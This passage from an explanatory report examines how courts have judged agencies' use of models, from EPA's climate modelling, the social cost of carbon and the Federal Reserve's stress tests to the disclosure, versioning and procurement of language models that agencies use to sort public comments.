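Since standards reduce emissions rather than end them, EPA also halved the estimated effect, to 0.019 °C by 2100. It called even the larger figures *de minimis*, meaning too trivial for the law to consider. For comparison, it noted that measured global temperature varied by 0.14 °C between 2016 and 2025.

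EPA said it was assuming, for the purposes of the rule, that the models were valid. Arguing from assumptions that one's opponents accept is legitimate, but the models supply only the 0.037 °C figure. EPA itself concluded that 0.037 °C is too little to matter, and its comparison with past variation does little to support that conclusion. A permanent shift in the world's average temperature could do harm even if scientists could not detect it from one year to the next.

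EPA also cited legal decisions that treated effects of about one per cent as trivial, and described the halved effect as approximately one per cent of projected warming. The share is closer to 1.5 per cent using EPA's own figures for warming after 2027. At one point the rule also gives 0.013 °C, the figure for 2050, as the effect through 2100. These errors hardly change the argument, but commenters tend to catch such errors when they see an analysis before it becomes final.

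The harder question is whether to judge each source of emissions separately. In 2009 EPA estimated that the vehicles covered by the law produced 4.3 per cent of the world's annual greenhouse gas emissions, and it reasoned that a problem with many small causes can only be solved if each contributor does its part. If an agency looks at one source at a time, almost any source can seem trivial. A climate model can't settle whether to group sources, because it will calculate the effect of whatever group the user chooses. The D.C. Circuit held in 2012 that the effectiveness of future standards was not part of the endangerment question. EPA now argues that emissions do not "contribute" to a danger if removing them would make no material difference to it. After *Loper Bright*, the judges will have to decide for themselves whether the statute allows that reading.

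Many of the challengers object to how EPA introduced the modelling as well as to its conclusions. According to the Climate Litigation Database, a public record of climate lawsuits, four petitions have asked EPA to take comments on the modelling. In July 2026 a large group of states, cities and environmental organisations asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post hostile to the challengers, quotes their complaint that EPA had used "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs" and dismisses it as "beyond trivial".

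Failing to open a model to comment is a serious matter, since EPA lost *McLouth Steel* for doing so. But the agency has a reasonable reply. In *Sierra Club*, the court tolerated late modelling because the public had already commented on the method, and in 2025 several commenters sent EPA their own climate projections. Most used a different model from EPA's, and EPA says their results were generally similar to its own.

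On 5 October 2026 the court refused to pause the case or suspend the repeal, according to the Climate Litigation Database. It left the judges who will decide the case to rule on a request to add material to the administrative record. The case was still pending on 19 November (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

### Putting a price on a tonne of carbon dioxide

Even a temperature change of a few hundredths of a degree would affect the whole world for a very long time. The social cost of carbon is an attempt to express such effects in money, as the estimated damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

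Economists start with a projection of population, income and emissions. They run a climate model on it twice, the second time with some extra carbon dioxide, and the difference between the runs is the extra warming in each future year. A set of equations called a damage function puts a monetary value on the harm from that warming, such as deaths from heat, poorer harvests and flooded property. Finally, the economists discount each year's damage to its value today so that they can add the years together.

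EPA used the first half of this chain in its futility argument. The National Academies had endorsed FaIR in a 2017 report on how to estimate the social cost of carbon, and researchers developed BRICK in response to a recommendation in the same report. But EPA stopped at temperature and sea level, and compared those with costs that it put in the trillions of dollars.

Discounting can matter more than anything in the climate model. If a tonne emitted today will do $1,000 of damage in 100 years, and the annual discount rate is r, its value today is

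$1,000 / (1 + r)^100

| Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|
| 2% | $138 |
| 3% | $52 |
| 5% | $7.60 |
| 7% | $1.15 |

The predicted damage is the same in every row. Market interest rates provide some evidence about which discount rate to use, since they show how people trade money now for money later. But the choice also depends on how much the living owe people not yet born, which no agency can measure.

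Agencies must also decide whose damage to count. In 2021 federal agencies used an estimate of about $51 a tonne, based on worldwide damage and a 3 per cent discount rate. The first Trump administration had counted only damage within the United States and used rates of 3 and 7 per cent, which gave about $1 to $7. In 2023 EPA went back to worldwide damage, adopted newer research and a central rate of 2 per cent, and arrived at $190. American road vehicles emit very roughly 1.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so one year's emissions do about $285 billion of damage at the highest of these values and $1.5 billion at the lowest. Someone who saw only these totals could easily think the disagreement was about climate science, when it was about ethics.

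### Leaving the value at zero

An agency that leaves climate damage out to avoid these arguments can still lose in court. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set fuel economy standards for light trucks, it compared the costs of stricter standards with their benefits but gave no value to the reduction in carbon dioxide, because published estimates varied so widely. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in California, ruled that this was arbitrary. The judges accepted that there was a range of possible values but wrote that the right one was "certainly not zero". The agency had put a price on other uncertain effects, including traffic noise and congestion, so uncertainty alone could not explain omitting this one.

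A federal judge in Colorado reached a similar conclusion in *High Country Conservation Advocates v. United States Forest Service* (2014). The Forest Service had included the social cost of carbon in a draft study of a coal mine's expansion. It then removed that figure, saying the calculation was impossible, but kept its estimate of the mine's economic benefits.

Agencies can decline to use the social cost of carbon if they give good reasons. In *EarthReports v. FERC* (2016), the D.C. Circuit let federal energy regulators leave it out of their review of a gas export terminal. The regulators had explained that experts disagreed about the discount rate and that nobody had established how large a cost should count as significant.

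The same pattern appears when agencies decide whether to analyse climate change at all. Wentz (2025), in *Climate Science and Natural Resource Litigation*, surveyed American cases from 2007 to 2024 about forests, fisheries, rangelands and fresh water. Agencies often said that the effects of climate change were too uncertain to affect their decisions, sometimes because they lacked tools to measure those effects precisely. Courts generally expected agencies to address the uncertainty with accepted scientific methods, including climate models. In about two-fifths of the cases, courts sent the decision back for more work on climate or environmental change. They deferred to the agency in the rest, and Wentz found that much depended on the facts of each case.

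An agency that uses the social cost of carbon has to defend the choices behind it. In *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016), manufacturers challenged efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators. They objected that the department had counted climate benefits worldwide but costs only in the United States. The department had already answered this in its rule by explaining that carbon dioxide released in one country affects the climate everywhere. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the explanation and noted that the manufacturers had identified no foreign costs that the department missed.

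When groups of states sued over the federal estimate itself in *Missouri v. Biden* and *Louisiana v. Biden*, appeals courts dismissed both cases because the estimate had not yet harmed anyone. The states would have to wait to sue until a rule used it.

Federal policy has since moved back towards omitting the value. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that had produced the estimates and told EPA to consider eliminating those estimates from federal decisions. Guidance from the White House budget office in May 2025 told agencies not to put a monetary value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute plainly requires it, and to do only the minimum required if one does. The guidance does not overrule the 2008 decision, so an agency that prices other uncertain effects but not emissions may still have to explain the difference to a court.

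Agencies that use language models can make a similar mistake. An agency may decide that it is too hard to estimate how many objections its comment-sorting tool misses. If it then relies on the tool as though it had found them all, it has assumed that the number is zero.

### The charge of false precision

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the models behind the social cost of carbon are close to useless for making policy. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), he argued that modellers can get almost any result they like by choosing the discount rate. He also wrote that the damage functions have no real basis in theory or data, especially for warming well beyond anything people have experienced. The models are almost no help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe, though that chance may be the best reason to cut emissions.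 Pindyck worried most that equations and computer code make the models' answers look like knowledge.

Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Models Are Wrong* makes a similar complaint about the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change. The review estimated economic losses 200 years ahead and projected that by 2100 climate change could push as many as 145 to 220 million more people in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa below an income of $2 a day. The article questions whether anyone can predict poverty that precisely so far ahead. It adds that Stern's team tested how much its results depended on its assumptions only after the economist William Nordhaus had attacked its choice of discount rate. By then critics could reasonably ask why the team had chosen that rate.

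Defenders of the models, among them the economists Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, reply that agencies have to weigh climate damage somehow and that a flawed estimate is better than none. A published model at least lets critics see the discount rate and try another. An official who relies on intuition also makes assumptions about the future, but nobody else can inspect them. The research has also improved. EPA's 2023 estimate drew on newer studies of how heat affects deaths, farming and energy use, although it still ranged from $120 to $340 depending on the discount rate.

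Pindyck's criticisms are strongest against a single estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. They do not support an estimate of zero, and Pindyck has long favoured a carbon price. The uncertainty matters more for some decisions than for others. A standard that costs $20 for each tonne it avoids passes a cost-benefit test if the damage is $51 or $190 a tonne, but fails if it is $7. The agency can say that its decision depends on counting damage abroad and giving weight to the distant future, so that critics can dispute those choices.

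### Predicting what shareholders will do

In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule to make it easier for shareholders to replace company directors. Investors who had held at least 3 per cent of a company's voting power for three years could put their own candidates in the voting materials the company sends out. The law required the SEC to consider the rule's effects on efficiency, competition and the raising of capital, so the agency had to predict how often shareholders would use the rule and how boards would react.

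The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), finding that the SEC had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits". The SEC expected shareholders to use the rule often when it described the benefits, but rarely when it estimated the costs. It had also suggested, without evidence, that boards might choose not to spend money opposing the shareholders' candidates, even though commenters had given it figures from earlier contests in which companies spent heavily.

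The judges also rejected the SEC's reading of mixed research on whether dissident directors improve a company's performance, although courts usually defer to agencies on such questions. The legal scholars James Cox and Benjamin Baucom argued in 2012 that the court had demanded more of the SEC than Congress had. Their argument has some merit when applied to the research, but the SEC's contradictory assumptions would be hard to defend under any standard. The Ninth Circuit had objected to much the same thing in the fuel economy case, when it said the agency could not "put a thumb on the scale".

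An agency could easily repeat the SEC's mistake when it justifies using a language model. It might claim large savings because staff will no longer read most comments, and also claim few errors because staff will check the model's work carefully. The two estimates would be consistent only if they assumed the same amount of staff time.

### A merger model on trial

In 2017 the Justice Department sued to stop AT&T, which owned the satellite television service DirecTV, from buying Time Warner, which owned channels including CNN and HBO. The department's expert, the economist Carl Shapiro, used a bargaining model to predict that the merger would raise television prices.

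In the model, each side's power in a negotiation depends on what it loses if the talks fail. Suppose a cable company with a million subscribers can't agree on a price with Time Warner and loses its channels. If 10 per cent of subscribers leave, and a fifth of those switch to AT&T's DirecTV, AT&T gains 20,000 customers. At a profit of $40 each, that is worth $800,000 a month. Once AT&T owns Time Warner, this gain offsets part of Time Warner's loss from a failed negotiation, so the combined company can hold out for a higher price. If the two sides split the difference, the price rises by about $400,000 a month. These figures are only illustrative, but the predicted increase is directly proportional to the share of subscribers who leave, so halving that share to 5 per cent halves the increase.

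Shapiro's full model predicted that the merger would cost consumers about $286 million a year. In *United States v. AT&T* (2018), Judge Richard Leon rejected the model after a six-week trial. Leon accepted that the theory could be sound but found the inputs unreliable. Shapiro had taken the share of departing subscribers partly from a consultant's report for Charter, a cable competitor of AT&T. The model also left out Time Warner's existing long-term contracts, which would hold prices down for years. AT&T's own expert found no sign that earlier mergers between channel owners and distributors had raised prices. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2019.

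Leon could be much more demanding than the judges in *Sierra Club* because in a merger trial the judge makes the decision rather than reviewing an agency's. The Justice Department was a party to the case and had to prove that the merger would probably reduce competition substantially. Its expert, Shapiro, got no deference for working for the government. AT&T's lawyers could cross-examine him about each input and call another economist to rebut him, and Leon was free to believe whichever witness was more convincing. On appeal, Leon's findings of fact received deference, as a trial judge's usually do.

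A regulator that wants to restrict a company's language model may therefore need different evidence depending on how it acts. If it writes a rule based on test results, it will mainly have to show that relying on the tests was reasonable. If it sues the company, it may have to persuade a judge that the tests predict what the model does for real users, while the company's experts, who probably know the model better, dispute this.

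## Documentation and disclosure

A company whose language model ends up in court usually knows far more about it than the regulator does. The public is at the same disadvantage when an agency relies on its own model. Disclosure reduces this disadvantage by giving outsiders enough information to find a mistake and judge how much it matters.

### What outsiders need to check a model

Someone who doubts the estimate of 840 µg/m³ for the chimney needs the plume formula, the emission rate and weather data used in it, and a list of the assumptions, such as that none of the gas settles on the way. They also need the computer code for the version the agency ran, because a programmer can make a mistake when coding a correct equation. Finally, they need to know the model's limits, for example that its curves for the plume's spread are based on few measurements beyond a kilometre.

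EPA provides nearly all of this for AERMOD. It posts the source code, user's guide and test cases online. Each version is numbered by date, so version 24142 dates from the 142nd day of 2024. A factory owner who has the state's input files can run the same version and should get the same answer.

EPA's nonbinding *Guidance on the Development, Evaluation, and Application of Environmental Models* (2009) asks staff to record a model's purpose, its theory, the source of its numerical values, its uncertainties and how the results bear on the decision. EPA prefers to avoid proprietary models, whose owners do not share the code, but accepts that one is sometimes the most reliable model available. When staff use one, EPA wants them to explain publicly the theory behind it, how the software was checked for errors, and why the results are good enough for the decision. It also wants outsiders to get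 the input and output data, as far as practicable, so that they can replicate the results.

An agency that rents a commercial language model, like one that uses a proprietary air model, can't publish the code, so it has to publish more about how it tested and used the model.

### Models the public never saw

In *McLouth Steel* (1988), a steel company asked EPA to remove one of its wastes from the hazardous waste list. EPA refused after running the "vertical and horizontal spread" model, which predicts how far chemicals leaching out of waste will contaminate groundwater. EPA had never asked for comments on the model. It argued that the model was only a statement of policy, which an agency can adopt without comment. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because EPA treated the model's basic equations as settled and showed almost no willingness to reconsider them.

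EPA had mentioned the model in its notices, but so briefly that McGarity and Wagner call the reference almost hidden. It also answered the company's criticisms during the later proceeding, but the judges thought those answers showed a "closed mind" and therefore did not make up for the missing comment period. An agency could repeat the mistake with a language model if it adopted one prompt for screening every petition of a certain kind and then refused to discuss the prompt in individual cases.

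EPA handled disclosure much better in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA*. It had used a general model of air pollution from a typical factory to help decide which chemicals were dangerous in small quantities. The court noted that EPA had explained the basis for the model in its proposal, justified its assumptions, asked for comments on them, answered the significant comments and changed some of the model's settings as a result. McGarity and Wagner turned these remarks into a checklist. An agency should describe the model in some detail, identify its assumptions, explain why they are valid in the particular case, and specifically ask for comments on them. EPA still lost the case because the model did not suit the chemical in question, a mismatch the manufacturers could see because of EPA's disclosure.

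An agency that discloses only part of its model can also lose in court. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration raised the daily driving limit for lorry drivers from 10 hours to 11, and justified the change with a cost-benefit analysis that relied on a model of how crashes become more likely as drivers tire. But it revealed its method for calculating the effect of long hours at the wheel only when it issued the final rule. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. FMCSA* (2007), the consumer group Public Citizen showed the D.C. Circuit what it would have said about the method. The judges found the criticisms credible enough to matter and struck down the 11-hour limit.

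The agency brought the limit back in December 2007 with an interim rule, and asked for comments only as that rule took effect. The critics had won a chance to be heard, but the final rule, issued in November 2008, kept the limit, and drivers may still drive for 11 hours.

### The Federal Reserve's secret models

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept much more consequential models largely secret for years. Every year it uses them to estimate how large banks would fare in a severe recession. It writes a scenario, a hypothetical path for unemployment, house prices and other variables, and combines it with data from each bank. According to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), 21 component models then project the bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters.

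The main result is the bank's capital ratio: its shareholders' equity as a percentage of its assets, after an adjustment for how risky the assets are. Since 2020 the Fed has used this result to set part of each bank's capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer:

Buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

Suppose a bank with $1 trillion in risk-adjusted assets starts with a capital ratio of 12 per cent, the Fed's models project a low of 9.5 per cent, and planned dividends come to 0.5 per cent of those assets. Its buffer is the projected fall plus the dividends, which comes to 3 per cent, or $30 billion. If the Fed revises an equation and the projected low falls to 9 per cent, the bank needs another $5 billion of capital, although nothing about the bank has changed.

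The Fed used to publish descriptions of the models and lists of their main variables, but not the full equations. In 2019 it explained that banks might use the details to improve their test results without reducing their risks.

On 24 December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute (2024), which represents large banks, and four other business groups sued the Fed in a federal court in Ohio. Their complaint resembles the steel company's. They argued that the models determine how much capital a bank must legally hold, so the Fed had to open them to comment like any other binding rule. They answered the Fed's reason for secrecy by arguing that supervisors could watch for banks that exploited the models, and that if a bank could improve its result without becoming safer, the model had a flaw that outside experts could help fix.

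The Fed had promised changes the day before, in *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework of administrative law* (2024). The banks welcomed the promise but sued anyway, because their deadline for challenging some of the Fed's earlier decisions was only two months away. In May 2025 the Fed agreed to disclose the models, as Risk.net reported in *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*. The court put the case on hold, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve*. The judge had not ruled on whether the secrecy was legal, so the episode is weaker precedent than *McLouth Steel*.

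In October 2025 the Fed published its models' equations, variables and coefficients (the numbers that set how strongly each variable affects the result). It also published each model's assumptions and limits, the reasons for its design, and the alternatives staff had considered. It proposed to publish this documentation every year and to take comments on any "material" change before using it. *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a Fed staff memo (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), defines a material change as one that would move any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or all the banks' ratios by an average of at least 0.1 points. For the bank in the example, 0.2 points is $2 billion.

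That definition would be useful for language models too. An agency can't invite public comment every time it corrects a typo in a prompt, but it could decide in advance to report any change that alters more than, say, one per cent of the model's answers on a fixed set of comments.

### Barr's objection

Michael Barr, a Fed governor and its former head of bank supervision, set out ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He expected banks to study the models and buy more of whatever assets the models treated as safer than they are. Banks could also make their balance sheets look safer before the test, or take out short-lived hedges that reduced their losses on paper but would be hard to maintain in a real crisis. If many banks bought the same assets, they would all be exposed to the same shock.

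Barr also doubted that comments would make the models more accurate. Banks have reason to object to equations that overstate their losses but not to ones that understate them, so a Fed that responds to comments could gradually lower its requirements. Annual reviews might make staff slower to update the models when banks invent new products. Banks might copy the Fed's models instead of developing their own view of their risks. And the Fed could not make the equations secret again if disclosure turned out to be a mistake.

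According to Barr, the revised models of losses would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, or about $115 billion of capital. The Fed expected that changes to its model of banks' income would largely offset this increase. Barr was sceptical because that model would rely on the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, which gives banks a reason to be optimistic.

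Other officials thought the benefits were greater. Waller (2025) argued that disclosure would make the Fed more accountable, build confidence that the test was fair and bring in useful criticism. Michelle Bowman, who had succeeded Barr as head of supervision, told the board it had known of the problems for years. She was disappointed that it had taken a lawsuit to make the board act (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Aiken and colleagues acknowledged that disclosure could lead banks to rely on similar models and could delay improvements, but expected investors to use the information to judge banks better.

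The Fed approved the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr again dissenting. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed will ask for comments on scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028 so that it includes only results from models the public has had a chance to comment on (Anadolu Ajansı, *Fed, bankaların stres testine yönelik değişiklikleri tamamladı*, 2026). The Fed expects requirements to vary about half as much from year to year and to stay roughly the same overall.

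The comments had some effect. Before the vote, Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that Bowman attributed two provisions of the final framework to the comments. 鲍 reported in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that the Fed also asked for further comments on how to model banks' noninterest income. Noninterest income is part of the income model that Barr had doubted.

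Nobody yet knows how much banks will exploit the published models. Barr pointed out that the Fed conceded banks would exploit them more than before but did not estimate the effect on capital. The banks were right that secrecy can hide a model's flaws from people who could fix them. Their argument is less persuasive about how quickly the Fed would fix a flaw that benefits banks, because the people most likely to notice it would have little reason to report it.

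### Published tests and published prompts

Companies have exploited public models before. In the 1970s American power companies built taller chimneys, partly because air models predicted less pollution at ground level from them. In the plume formula, raising the effective height from 50 to 100 metres cuts the estimate at the same spot from 840 to about 20 µg/m³, although the plant emits just as much. Much of the pollution travelled farther instead. In 1977 Congress stopped plants from claiming credit for chimneys taller than good engineering required. Keeping the formula secret would have made it harder for power companies to exploit, but also harder for everyone else to see what they were doing.

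Developers of language models can exploit published tests even more directly, by training a model on the questions. This can raise the model's score without improving the ability the test is supposed to measure. A regulator therefore has good reason to keep some questions secret, but that doesn't justify concealing what the test measures, how the regulator scores the answers or the test's known weaknesses.

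A regulator can also solve part of the problem through timing. The Fed proposed to test banks on their balance sheets as of 30 September and to publish the draft scenarios around 15 October. Banks would see the scenarios too late to rearrange their assets for that year's test, although they could still prepare for the equations, which change more slowly. A regulator testing a language model could require the developer to submit a fixed version before the questions are published. The regulator would then need new questions for the next version.

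An agency that uses a language model to sort comments has to consider that commenters may try to game it. If the agency publishes its prompt while comments are still coming in, an advocacy group could word thousands of form letters so that the model flags every one as a serious objection. Staff would have to read them all, and the tool would save little time. The agency could avoid this by describing the tool and its test results in the proposal and releasing the exact prompt once comments close.

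That compromise would be risky if the language model's output helped justify the rule. An agency that used a model to estimate a rule's cost to small businesses, for instance, would have to disclose its method in time for public comment, as *Owner-Operator* shows. The law is less clear on a tool that only sorts letters, which has less bearing on the substance of the rule.

### What developers publish

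Developers usually publish a document called a system card or model card with each major new language model. The idea comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2019), which proposed a short standard description of a model's intended uses, its performance across different groups of people and its limits. System cards for the leading language models are now often very long, and describe the developer's tests of what the model can do, how readily it helps with dangerous requests and how it behaves when it works on its own.

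Leading developers of language models disclose little about how they made them. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data, training method and the computing power used, citing competition and safety. Other leading developers withhold much of the same information. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Alexander Wan and colleagues, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers also changed some of the questions. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use the models after release. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose this information if it wants to.

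A system card helps an agency choose a model and learn about some of its general weaknesses, but it rarely covers the agency's own task. A developer's report that its model answers difficult law questions well doesn't show whether the model will notice a farmer's two-line objection among 100,000 comments.

European law requires developers to write down more than they publish. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe must keep technical documentation, give some of it to businesses that build products on the model, and provide more to regulators on request. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a form for this purpose. The form covers:

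- the model's name, release date, size and general design
- how the developer distributes it, and the uses the developer permits
- the main steps and choices in training
- where the training data came from and how the developer selected it
- the computing power and energy used in training

The form marks each item according to who may see it. Companies that build on the model receive the practical information they need, while much of the training detail goes only to regulators. Developers who sign the code promise to keep old versions of the form for ten years after a model's release. They do not have to publish the form, and a US agency that buys the same model has no right to the regulators' copy.

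The AI Act also requires a public summary of the training content, including a list of the internet domains that supplied the most text. An agency could check the list for regulations.gov, where US agencies post the comments they receive. If the site appears, the model may have seen old comments together with the agency's replies, and a test using those comments could make it look better than it is. The model may have seen them even if the site doesn't appear, because the list covers only the largest sources.

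### What an agency can record without the developer

Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, has drawn up a list of questions for agencies that may be using AI to write rules. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, describes how the group submitted them as a comment on a proposed rule about the employment of federal staff. They ask:

1. Did the agency use AI, and if so how?
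2. Which product did it use, and how did it choose the product?
3. How did it buy the product?
4. Did anyone train the product further for a particular purpose?
5. What kinds of data did the product train on?
6. What prompts or other inputs did the agency give it?
7. What did it produce?
8. How did staff use the output?
9. How did staff check the output?
10. How did the agency protect security and privacy?
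11. Did anyone outside the agency develop, modify, provide or use the AI?

An agency can answer most of these from its own files. Only the fifth plainly depends on the developer, though the agency may also need help with the fourth and eleventh if a contractor adapted the model. Agencies therefore can't blame AI companies' secrecy for most gaps in their disclosure.

To answer the sixth and seventh questions properly, the agency has to plan ahead and record the exact version of the model, the full prompt, the date, and settings such as how much randomness it allowed. If a contractor's software adds its own instructions to the prompt, the agency should get a copy of them. It should also store each input with the model's answer and note any changes that staff made.

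For 100,000 comments, this record would be a modest spreadsheet, with each row showing a comment's number, whether the model flagged it, and whether a person read it. A farmer who never got a reply could look up their letter and see what happened to it. Critics of regulatory models can rarely check individual cases this directly. Someone who lives near a factory, for example, usually can't find out how an air model treated their street without running the model.

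The agency may not have to release all of this. Ascher accepts that the disclosure duties in the Administrative Procedure Act may not cover every use of AI. Agencies also normally leave internal drafts and staff discussions out of the administrative record, and they could argue for leaving out a language model's output too. That argument is fairly strong when an official uses the model to polish a paragraph, but weaker when the model's answer determines whether anyone reads a comment. Ascher adds that if a commenter makes legal arguments for disclosure, the agency probably has to give a reasoned reply, whether or not it agrees to disclose.

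### Versions that change and answers that vary

Recording the version is only useful if the name always refers to the same model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84 per cent of the time and the June version 51 per cent. Those models are obsolete, but an agency could have the same problem if it tested a newer model in the spring and used it under the same name in the summer. Developers generally let customers choose a dated version that stays fixed, and an agency should use one.

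Developers eventually withdraw these versions too. Anthropic's policy has been to give customers at least 60 days' notice. A major rule can take more than a year to go from proposal to final version, and lawsuits can add years more, so the model that sorted the comments may be unavailable by the time a judge hears the case. In 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but preserving the weights doesn't give critics a way to run the model.

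Judges review the administrative record rather than running the model, so the saved answers are the important evidence in court. A retired model is a bigger problem for an agency that has to redo part of its work after losing a case, or for a critic who wants to find out what else the tool would have missed.

Even a fixed version may give different answers to the same prompt. Users can often switch off the random draw that causes most of this variation, but rounding can still cause some. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. Language models add a great many numbers, and the order can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is handling. Occasionally the difference changes a word,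 and everything after that word may change too.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They switched off the random draw, gave one openly available model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on other requests, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

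Exact repetition is therefore possible, but it requires control over the computers that run the model. An agency can have that control if it downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own machines. It can also keep that version for as long as it likes. The model may be less capable than the alternatives, but the tradeoff could be worthwhile for a simple task like sorting letters.

### What a contract can demand

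Agencies that buy a commercial model have limited power to demand information about it. Long-standing federal purchasing rules favour buying commercial software on the same licence terms as other customers, and suppliers generally don't have to provide technical information that they don't give the public. These rules save money and encourage companies to sell to the government. They cause little trouble for software such as word processors, because agencies don't have to explain how a word processor works to justify a regulation.

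*FAR from the APA*, a commentary from the Center for Progressive Reform, warns that using AI to make regulatory decisions could bring the Federal Acquisition Regulation into conflict with the Administrative Procedure Act. Its example is SweetREX, an AI tool that reviews regulations and runs mainly on Google's Gemini. The center argues that if the language model gave weight to a factor that Congress did not intend the agency to consider, the agency did too, and had no way of knowing it.

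The concern is reasonable, but the last part is overstated. Officials can't inspect every influence on a human colleague's recommendation either, and courts usually look at the reasons the agency gave. An agency can also test a model for some improper influences, for example by changing only the company's name in a comment to see whether the model's answer changes. It can't test for an influence nobody has thought of, and information about the model's training might have suggested what to test for.

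The White House has asked for somewhat more disclosure. In December 2025 its budget office told agencies buying language models to obtain at least a model or system card, the developer's policy on acceptable uses, guidance for users and a way to report problems. But under the presidential order behind that policy, the office also had to avoid, where practicable, requiring developers to reveal weights or other sensitive technical data. Most large developers already publish the required minimum.

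Agencies can negotiate for more than a supplier's usual licence provides. The purchasing rules accept that licence only if it meets the government's needs. An agency that may have to defend its decision in court can reasonably say it needs a stable version of the model and a complete log of its own use. A developer could agree to both without revealing trade secrets. The training data would be much harder to get.

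| What critics expect | What the agency can provide alone | What needs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | Nothing, unless the weights are public | The weights, which would explain little by themselves |
| Data | The comments, prompts and answers | The training data |
| Assumptions | Those in the prompt and in the way staff use the answers | The choices made in training |
| Code | The agency's own software | The developer's software |
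| Version | The exact name and date of use | Continued access, and notice of changes |
| Known limits | Failures in the agency's own tests | Failures the developer found in its tests |

An agency can therefore meet most of the standard for its own use of a language model but little of it for the model itself. Under the *Chemical Manufacturers* checklist, it can describe the tool and ask for comments, but it can't identify all the assumptions, so it has to rely on test results, whereas EPA could explain its reasoning. If the developer won't guarantee access to the model version for the length of a lawsuit, the agency should finish those tests and save the answers while it still has access.

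## Matching a model to its intended use

A model's test results on one job may be a poor guide to how it will perform on another. Modellers use the term application niche for the conditions in which a model's designers meant it to be useful. The plume formula's niche, for example, includes a steady release of gas that neither settles nor reacts. Someone who enters the emission rate of a heavy dust will still get a plausible-looking concentration.

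Judges who normally defer to EPA have repeatedly overturned its decisions because the model did not fit its intended use. In those cases, they had to distinguish the simplifications every model needs from those that make its answer irrelevant.

### A solid in a model for gases

The clearest example is the D.C. Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994), which concerned methylene diphenyl diisocyanate (MDI), a chemical used to make polyurethane foam. Under the Clean Air Act, a factory that cut its hazardous emissions by 90 per cent early could wait six more years to meet a stricter standard. The factory could also offset a smaller cut in one pollutant with a larger cut in another. But if the first pollutant was on EPA's "high risk" list, each extra ton cut from an ordinary pollutant counted as only a tenth of a ton.

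To decide which chemicals to put on the list, EPA modelled a typical factory that emitted ten tons a year of an imaginary pollutant from one ten-metre chimney. The model predicted a concentration of 5.02 µg/m³ nearby. EPA generally listed a chemical if this prediction was at least ten times the concentration a person could breathe for 70 years without harm. That safe level was 0.05 µg/m³ for MDI, so the prediction was about 100 times higher. EPA used the same 5.02 µg/m³ for all 189 pollutants covered by the law, so the comparisons differed only in the health data.

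The model's hypothetical pollutant was a gas at 20°C. MDI is a solid at that temperature and even at 37°C, and it typically travels as fine particles, which the manufacturers said would settle quickly. EPA answered that MDI was probably hotter when it left the factory, but had no evidence for this. The court struck down the listing "for want of a rational relationship between the model and the molecule". It also rejected EPA's use of the health data.

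The judges wrote that a model is supposed to simplify reality, and that the usual test is whether its results are useful. The manufacturers had also complained that MDI escapes mainly from leaks around a factory, not from a chimney. EPA admitted that modeling leaks as if they came from a chimney generally makes the predicted concentration too high. The manufacturers still lost on this point because they had no specific evidence that MDI differed from other pollutants in this respect.

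The court added that it would examine a model more closely the more rigidly an agency applied it. EPA had proposed a "reality check", under which it would list a chemical only if at least one factory emitted more than ten tons of it a year. The manufacturers submitted data indicating that no factory emitted that much MDI. But because only large factories reported their emissions, EPA dropped the check from the final rule and therefore dismissed the data as irrelevant. The check would probably have kept MDI off the list even though the model suited it so badly.

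### A landfill in a beaker

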